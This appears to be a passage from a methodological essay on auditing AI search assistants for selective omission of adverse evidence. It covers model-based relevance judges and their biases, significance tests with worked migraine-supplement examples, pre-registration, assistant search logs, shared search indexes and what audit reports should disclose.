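*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) compared four ways of dividing relevance judgments between people and a model at TREC 2024: people judged everything, people judged only what the model hadn't discarded, people corrected the model's labels, or the model judged alone. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) argues that the evidence doesn't support replacing people with models, which it says the study's preliminary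 conclusions strongly imply. In an audit, letting the model filter first is risky because a person will never see an adverse trial that the model wrongly discarded. Having people correct the model's labels avoids this, but an assessor who sees the model's label first may go along with it.

A possible compromise is to train a small classifier for each question on one person's labels and use it to judge the remaining documents. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) found that these classifiers matched human judgments better than asking a language model directly. Each classifier needs enough human labels to learn from, so this approach makes most sense when an auditor will reuse the same questions for many assistants.

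### Judges related to the assistant or the retriever

A model judge's scores are especially doubtful if the same model also helped choose the documents. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) showed this with 60 search systems from TREC 2024 and a model-based judge called UMBRELA. When UMBRELA reordered each system's results and then scored them, its scores were well above the 0.68 to 0.72 given by human labels. On the original results, its ranking of the systems was very close to the human one.

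An audit can have the same problem if the assistant selects its sources with one model and the auditor judges relevance with the same model or a close relative. The auditor's model will tend to rate the sources the assistant kept as relevant and the ones it dropped as irrelevant, so omissions will be hard to find.

Model judges also favor text from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared pairs of answers from those families in 9,312 trials. No judge assessed its own answers. A family's answers may win because they are better, so the researchers compared how often the same family's answers won with its own judge and with the others. Yi's answers won 49.7% of the time with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the others. For Qwen, the figures were 62.0% and 54.4%.

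All four families showed this preference, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A simpler comparison between each judge's support for its own family and its support for the others had made the Yi judge look unbiased, because Yi's answers were the weakest. *Play Favorites* (2025) found the same kind of preference in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges, so the size of the effect probably depends on the models and the method.

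An auditor may not know whose text an assistant's developer used for training, and a judge related to the model that wrote the text may favor the assistant. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured this bias in models trained on another model's text. The bias averaged 8.9% when the judge and the writer belonged to the same series, and 2.8% when they came from the same family but different series. It was as high as 19.3% when the writer had inherited from the judge.

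In these last three experiments, models judged other models' output. A relevance judge mostly reads third-party pages, so its labels may be less biased. The bias matters more when the judge reads the assistant's answer, for example to decide whether a missing trial would have changed it. The auditor should then use a judge from a different company. If the audit compares assistants from several companies, the same panel of judges from different companies should assess every assistant, and a person should check each adverse omission before the auditor reports it.

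### Wrong verdicts with all the evidence available

A complete pool doesn't guarantee correct conclusions. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced where an automated fact-checker went wrong on 293 claims. In one condition, they gave it a small store of passages that human annotators had already picked out as evidence, so finding the right passage was easy. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model read up to eight passages per claim and gave a verdict, and fixed rules checked whether the verdict had enough support.

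A single search retrieved all the annotated evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 62 of the 228 wrong, and in 56 of those cases the model had all the evidence but reached the wrong final verdict. Versions that searched repeatedly used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain.

On 34 claims that annotators had marked as true or false, the system answered that it didn't have enough information. It had all the evidence for 33 of them. The model itself left 15 of these undecided, and the checking rules overturned its verdict on the other 18. One of those 18 claims stated that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the sentence that refutes this and explained correctly that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The rules detected the contradiction and changed the verdict to "not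 enough information", which was also wrong.

A bigger model wouldn't necessarily fix this. Ten judge models with up to 122 billion parameters read the same passages and, depending on the model, failed to decide on 8% to 38% of the claims that the annotators had settled. The researchers hadn't checked that the evidence in this test was complete, so some of the judges may have been right to hold back.

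Retrieval still matters when evidence is hard to find. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when the system had to search all of Wikipedia or large web collections. On the Wikipedia claims, though, almost all of the loss came from claims that the annotators had marked as lacking evidence. The system got 49 of these 65 right with the small stores and only 14 with the whole of Wikipedia. In the larger search it found pages on the right subject and, against the annotators' labels, judged that they supported or refuted 48 of the 65 claims. Some of those verdicts may be correct, since the annotators could have missed evidence. But a model used to label stance in an audit could make the same mistake and count a page about standing desks as adverse evidence when it contains nothing clear about back pain.

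The model also gave different verdicts on 20 of the 293 claims when the researchers repeated identical requests. An auditor should therefore have the model label each document's stance more than once and have a person read the documents whose labels change. The assistant can make the same mistakes with the sources it cites. If it cites the no-benefit trial but describes the trial as finding an improvement, it still gets full credit when the auditor compares only the source lists. The auditor also has to compare each cited source with what the answer claims about it.

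## One set of citations judged against four references, and how to choose

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a supplement prevents migraines, and the assistant cites eight relevant sources, seven that support its answer and one that is adverse. The auditor runs the question through four reference retrievers, keeps 20 relevant documents from each, and labels their stance. Adverse documents make up 50% of the lexical set, 40% of the scholarly set, 20% of the dense set and 10% of the web-search set.

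Is one adverse source in eight suspiciously few? The auditor can work out how often it would happen by luck. If each citation were an independent draw from documents of which a share p is adverse, the chance of at most one adverse source in eight would be

P = (1 − p)⁸ + 8p(1 − p)⁷

The first term is the chance of no adverse sources, and the second is the chance of exactly one. With p = 0.5, they add up to 1/256 + 8/256, or 0.035.

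| Reference | Adverse documents | Expected among 8 citations | Chance of at most 1 | Chance of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 10 of 20 | 4.0 | 0.035 | 0.004 |
| Scholarly | 8 of 20 | 3.2 | 0.106 | 0.017 |
| Dense | 4 of 20 | 1.6 | 0.503 | 0.168 |
| Web search | 2 of 20 | 0.8 | 0.813 | 0.430 |

Only the comparison with the lexical reference suggests selective omission at the usual 5% significance level. The assistant cited slightly more adverse evidence than expected from the web-search reference.

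The last column shows that the auditor couldn't have flagged this assistant using the dense or web-search reference, whatever it had cited, because even eight supporting sources out of eight would have a probability above 5%. An assistant that cited no adverse evidence at all would need at least 14 citations to fall below 5% with the dense reference, and 29 with the web-search one. A high probability from either reference therefore doesn't show that the assistant chose its citations fairly.

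### Why the probabilities are less exact than they look

The formula treats the adverse share as known, but the auditor has only estimated it from the labels on 20 documents. If one of the ten adverse documents in the lexical set was mislabeled and is really a supporting one, the share drops to 45% and the probability rises from 0.035 to 0.063, which is enough to change the verdict.

Even with perfect labels, 20 documents are a small sample. Fisher's exact test, which compares two samples without assuming that either share is known, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.077 for 1 adverse source in 8 against 10 in 20. But the test assumes that the two lists are separate samples, and here they may share documents.

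The formula also assumes that each citation is an independent draw, but what a search agent finds first affects what it looks for next. Sharma and Suchdev cite an earlier benchmark, DeepHalluBench, in which agents favored evidence they found early or repeatedly.

In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how the order of search results affects what a research agent reads and searches for next. They gave a public agent 36 tasks from PERSPECTRUM, a collection of arguments for and against debated claims. The agent searched the same documents with either the supporting or the opposing ones ranked first. Each document had a score from −1 to 1 for the side it took. Reversing the order changed the average score of the first two documents the agent read by 0.58. Both runs in each pair started with the same query, but by the fourth search, 64% of the pairs had sent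 different ones.

In the migraine case, all seven supporting sources might have come from one search for the supplement's benefits, which would make them closer to one draw than to seven. In the extreme case, the assistant has made only two draws, and with the lexical share the chance of at most one adverse result is 0.75. Searching only for benefits would still be a fault in the assistant's query, but the auditor would be wrong to conclude that the assistant had rejected adverse sources one by one.

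An assistant may also have good reasons not to cite at random. If it favors large trials and most of the adverse documents report small ones, a low count of adverse citations could reflect sensible judgment. The auditor can check this by comparing the assistant's citations only with documents of similar quality, but that leaves fewer documents to compare.

### Choosing the reference after seeing the result

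An auditor who can choose the reference after seeing the citations can also choose the verdict, without falsifying anything. They can report the lexical result to criticise the assistant or the web-search result to defend it.

An honest auditor can make the same mistake by trying references until one gives an interesting result. Suppose the true adverse share is 20% and each assistant cites eight sources at random. About half of the assistants will cite at most one adverse source. An auditor who uses the lexical reference, with its share of 50%, will accuse all of that half of selective omission. The 5% standard limits false accusations to one in 20 only if the reference has the right share.

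The main safeguard is for the auditor to write down the reference, its settings, the queries, the depth cutoff, the labelling rules and the result that would count as a finding before looking at any citations. A dated copy left with someone else, or a published hash of the file, lets others check that the plan came first. Xiao and colleagues similarly fixed the pool of documents and the settings of their method before the evaluation in their experiments. If the plan fails, perhaps because a search service closes halfway through, the auditor can switch references but should report the change and any results from the first one.

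The second safeguard is to report every reference tried, including those the auditor abandoned. A reader can tell that the verdict depends on the reference if the report gives all four probabilities, but not if it gives only 0.035.

An auditor who tests several references and would report a finding from any of them should also correct for the number of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each probability by that number. With four references, 0.035 becomes 0.14, which is not significant. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Holm's method when comparing two ChatGPT versions. That method is more lenient towards the second and later tests but treats the smallest probability the same way, so the result here is still not significant. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of Google's AI Overviews on medical questions, used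 the Benjamini–Hochberg method when comparing how often 12 websites appeared in the Overviews and in ordinary results. This method limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, and it also gives 0.14 in the migraine case.

These corrections account only for chance. If the lexical set contains too many adverse documents because of how the auditor worded the query, the result is misleading even if the auditor runs no other test. A stricter rule is to report selective omission only if every reference in the plan gives a probability below 5%. This rule needs no correction, because each extra reference can only make a finding harder to reach. But one poor reference with a very low adverse share can block every finding, as the web-search reference would here.

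Most audits cover many questions, so they have far more than eight citations. The auditor can add up the results for one main reference instead of testing each answer separately. Citations from the same answer still aren't independent, so the auditor should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole questions rather than individual citations, as Xiao and colleagues did.

### Which reference suits which question

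The four references give different results partly because each suits a different question. An auditor who starts with the question has much less freedom to choose a convenient reference.

| What the audit asks | Suitable reference | Queries and depth |
|---|---|---|
| What would a typical user have found? | the web engine that users would otherwise use | the user's own words, top three to ten results |
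| What would a diligent researcher have found? | several scholarly databases plus a web search | neutral and contrary queries, as deep as the auditor can label |
| Did a new version get worse? | the same documents and settings for both versions | the same questions, many runs of each |
| Did the assistant suppress what it had read? | the assistant's own search log | every source in the log for that answer |

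For the first question, the relevant comparison is with web search. The assistant's reader saw one adverse source in eight, and a reader of the search results would have seen about one in ten. The assistant's citations were no more one-sided than ordinary search results, which may be all a consumer group wants to know. They could still give an inaccurate picture, because the search results may be one-sided too.

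The reference search should be in the user's language, even if the assistant searched in another one. Jiang and colleagues recorded the queries behind thousands of ChatGPT answers and found that, for Chinese questions, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 in the fast "Instant" mode searched only in English in about 70% of runs. An auditor who wants to explain an omission should therefore also search in the language the assistant used.

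For the second question, the scholarly reference is a better starting point for a medical topic, ideally pooled with other retrievers. Its probability of 0.106 isn't low enough to show selective omission. But a diligent researcher would care less about this probability than about which trials are missing. If the largest trial on the subject was adverse and the assistant left it out, the omission is serious whatever the overall share.

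Documents that the auditor can't open make the share less certain. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) collected the sources that ten search assistants had cited and retrieved only 58% of the distinct URLs. The failures were concentrated on forums and question-and-answer sites, which often block automated visitors, so the retrieved pages were not a representative sample.

When a search has no chance of selecting some documents, Xiao and colleagues calculate the range of possible results. An auditor can do the same for documents that can't be read. Suppose the scholarly search also returned five relevant papers behind a paywall, and the auditor can't tell which side they take. If none is adverse, the adverse share is 8 of 25, or 32%. If all five are, it is 13 of 25, or 52%. The chance of at most one adverse source in eight is therefore between 0.027 and 0.218, so the verdict could depend on those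 five papers.

### Whether a new version got worse

For the third question, both versions should search the same documents, so the auditor should use a frozen crawl if they can control the assistant's search. Some bias in the reference matters less here because it affects both versions. A reference that overstates the adverse share makes both look bad, but the difference between them can still be informative.

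The auditor needs many runs of each version, because the same version gives different results each time. Jiang and colleagues asked ChatGPT 80 questions, 20 times each, with GPT-5.3 Instant and again with GPT-5.5 Instant. For both versions, the pages returned by searches in two runs of the same question had a Jaccard similarity of only about 0.30. More than 40% of the pages appeared in just one of the 20 runs. With one run per version, an auditor could easily mistake this variation for a change in quality.

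The version can also change without notice. In the same study, two sessions switched to a different model after 14 and 16 successful runs, so the auditor has to check which model produced each answer. The search system can also change while the model name stays the same. Search Engine Land's *Inside ChatGPT’s retrieval stack* reports that ChatGPT's paid Thinking mode retrieved 47 addresses per conversation in July 2026 and 34 in August, at the same effort setting. The drop came in the last week of July, before OpenAI updated the model on August 6. An auditor who compared June with September might have blamed the new model for a change in the search system.

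Xiao and colleagues also prove that one kind of statistical correction can't answer this question. Their method uses an agent's search records to estimate what the whole pool of documents supports, adjusting for the agent being more likely to read some documents than others. If the method works perfectly, it removes the difference the auditor wants to measure, because two versions that search the same pool will on average give the same corrected estimate even if one of them reads half as much adverse evidence.

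The practical advice is to run both versions and compare what they read or cited. In 4,800 searches that directly varied how documents were selected and when the search stopped, the corrected estimates correlated only weakly with the effect of selection (0.24 to 0.27). The direct effect of selection was moderately consistent across three repeats, but the effect of stopping was hardly consistent. An auditor who suspects that a new version stops searching too early will therefore need more runs than one who suspects that it selects the wrong documents.

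### The assistant's own log as the reference

An assistant can suppress a source only if its search found it, and only the assistant's own log can show that.

Some companies provide such a log to software developers. OpenAI offers a "sources" field that lists every address the model consulted, including those it didn't cite, and its log distinguishes searching from opening a page. The full list is available in the Responses API but not in the older Chat Completions API. xAI's *Citations* describes a similar list, returned by default, that includes sources the answer never mentions.

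These records cover answers from the API, which can differ a lot from answers in the consumer product. Jiang and colleagues ran the same questions through ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and Google. Even after 20 API runs per question, the API's sources and five pages of Google results together included only 26% to 28% of the pages ChatGPT had cited. An auditor who wants to accuse ChatGPT of suppressing a trial therefore needs the record of the ChatGPT answer itself. The researchers got such records from the data ChatGPT streams to the browser.

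Assistants normally cite only some of the pages they retrieve. In the chat histories that Amani and colleagues collected, ChatGPT cited 13% of the pages its searches returned, Claude 20%, DeepSeek 34% and Grok 2%. A single uncited adverse trial in a log is therefore weak evidence of suppression. The auditor has to check whether the assistant left out adverse sources more often than supporting ones.

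Suppose the log in the migraine case contains 24 relevant documents, and all eight of the assistant's citations are among them. The table shows two possible logs.

| | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse documents in the log | 12 | 3 |
| Adverse documents cited | 1 of 12 (8%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Supporting documents cited | 7 of 12 (58%) | 7 of 21 (33%) |
| Chance of citing at most 1 adverse document | 0.014 | 0.751 |

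The probabilities are for eight documents drawn at random from the 24 without replacement. With Log A, the assistant had plenty of adverse evidence and cited very little of it. With Log B, it treated the two sides equally, so if half of the available evidence is adverse, the fault is in its search. The assistant's answer and its results against all four outside references are the same in both cases.

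Even Log A doesn't prove that the assistant avoided sources because they were adverse. Jiang and colleagues found that ChatGPT was more likely to cite pages with long snippets. About 17% of cited snippets had at least 500 characters, compared with less than 2% of uncited ones. Amani and colleagues found that assistants tended to cite more popular sites. If the adverse documents are obscure papers with short snippets, either tendency could explain the gap.

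The auditor can test this by comparing adverse and supporting documents that had similar ranks, snippets and popularity. Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison between AI-generated and human-written pages in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*. They found that Google's AI Overviews cited AI-generated pages more often, even at the same search rank. Most of the difference came from cited pages that were not in the retrieved results, so an auditor should count citations from outside the log separately.

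The model may also never have opened a given page in the log. For *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026), the marketing consultancy RESONEO captured about 1,200 ChatGPT answers in July 2026. The searches returned about 58,000 addresses, and the model opened only 760 of them. In the fast mode that free users got, it usually received only a title and about 200 characters from near the top of the page. According to a Search Engine Land article by RESONEO's co-founder, ChatGPT cited 74% of the pages it opened and 7% of those it retrieved but didn't open.

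If the no-benefit finding comes after those first 200 characters, the model never received it. The auditor can say that the search returned the trial, but it would be unfair to say the model suppressed the finding. "Suppressed" fits better if the model opened the page, which contained the finding, and then omitted it from the answer.

The answer's text matters as well as its citations. Amani and colleagues found that pages the assistant had retrieved but not cited supported 14% to 53% of an answer's claims, depending on the assistant and the setting. An answer may therefore mention that a trial found no benefit without citing the trial. The source goes uncredited, but the reader still learns of the result.

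The log's main weakness is that the company controls it. Until July 21, 2026, ChatGPT's data stream included a field identifying the search system behind each result. The field then disappeared from every account RESONEO was monitoring. Strauss and colleagues, who suspected OpenAI of trimming its logs, propose a standard record that includes a permanent identifier and relevance score for each retrieved document. Anyone could then list the pages the assistant saw, check which it cited, and see whether it passed over high-scoring ones. The tools for this already exist, but a company would have to agree to publish the complete record.

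### When the assistant and the reference share an index

If the assistant and the reference retriever search the same index, neither can find a document missing from it. Suppose ten adverse trials exist, the shared index contains four, and the assistant cites three. The auditor reports that the assistant cited three of four adverse trials, or 75%, when it actually cited three of ten, or 30%. Running more queries or retrieving more results per query won't reveal the other six.

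Some shared indexes are easy to identify. Microsoft says that the web search tool in its Azure OpenAI service uses Bing, so Bing would be a poor independent check on an assistant built with that tool. DuckDuckGo might not be much better, because it has also relied on Bing.

How independent a reference is can depend on which version of the product someone uses. Search Engine Land reports that in August 2026, ChatGPT's paid Thinking mode got about 75% of its results from copies of Google's search results. The free Think mode got about 75% from OpenAI's own index and 3% from Google's ordinary web results. Google is therefore a fairly independent reference for free users' answers but much less independent for paid users' answers. These figures come from a consultancy that inferred the sources partly from the format of the results, and OpenAI could change the mix at any time.

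A shared index can still be useful when the auditor wants to study selection. If both searches use the same index, a gap in its coverage can't explain why one returned the trial and the other didn't. The auditor can then look at the queries, the ranking and the choice of citations. At least one reference should use a different index, to find evidence that the assistant's search couldn't have returned.

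### One standard reference or several

If every auditor used the same reference, with the same settings and depth, they could compare results across assistants and over time. AI companies could rerun the search themselves, and no auditor could pick a reference to suit a conclusion. Each auditor would also have only one set of documents to label.

But if every audit used the same standard reference, they would all miss the same evidence. Companies would also have a reason to tune their assistants to match that reference, which could raise their scores without improving their answers. And one engine covers only part of what others find. When Tannenbaum combined the pages that four AI search engines cited for the same prompts, each engine had cited between 11% and 43% of the total. The test used only ten prompts about AI-visibility software, which Tannenbaum's own company sells, so the exact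 figures may not apply to medical questions. Still, Tannenbaum concludes that choosing an engine is a sampling decision that auditors should disclose, and that applies to any audit.

Using several references shows whether a verdict depends on the choice of reference. An omission that appears under three of them is also harder to dismiss as a quirk of one ranking rule. However, using several references requires more labelling and creates more opportunities to emphasise a convenient result.

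A good compromise is to choose one main reference in advance to fit the audit's question, and use the others to test how much the result depends on that choice. If the migraine audit asked what a diligent researcher would have found, the main result would be the one from the scholarly reference, 0.106. The auditor would report no clear evidence of selective omission, give the range from 0.035 to 0.813, and list the important adverse trials the assistant left out. A single unchanged reference should matter more when comparing assistants over several years. The auditor should use several references and, if possible, the log when making a serious accusation about one answer.

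### What an audit report should disclose

*Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) points out that someone who searches with an AI model often can't tell which sources it could reach, what order they came in, how far down the list it looked, or which variant of the model did the work. An audit that leaves out the same details about its reference is no easier to check. Besides describing the material in its archive, the report should state:

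- the question the audit asks, and why the main reference suits it
- when the auditor fixed the plan, what changed afterwards, and whether anyone had already seen the assistant's citations
- every reference tried, with its results, including any the auditor dropped
- for each reference, the depth cutoff and the rule for merging duplicates, along with the archived queries and settings
- whether the assistant and the reference share an index, or that the auditor couldn't find out
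- the assistant's product, mode and account type, the number of runs, and whether its log was available and appeared complete
- who or what labelled relevance and stance, how often the labels were wrong in a check, and whether the assessor could see which system had found each document
- how many questions and documents dropped out at each stage. Selvam and Ghosh, for example, report that they started with 130 queries, had suitable pairs of documents for 125, and finished with 113 pairs
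- how many pages the auditor couldn't read, separately for the assistant and the reference. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, the figures were 11.7% for AI Overviews and 14.0% for ordinary results
- the counts behind every percentage, the number of tests, and any correction for them
- who paid for the audit, and whether the auditor sells services to AI companies or to websites that want assistants to cite them
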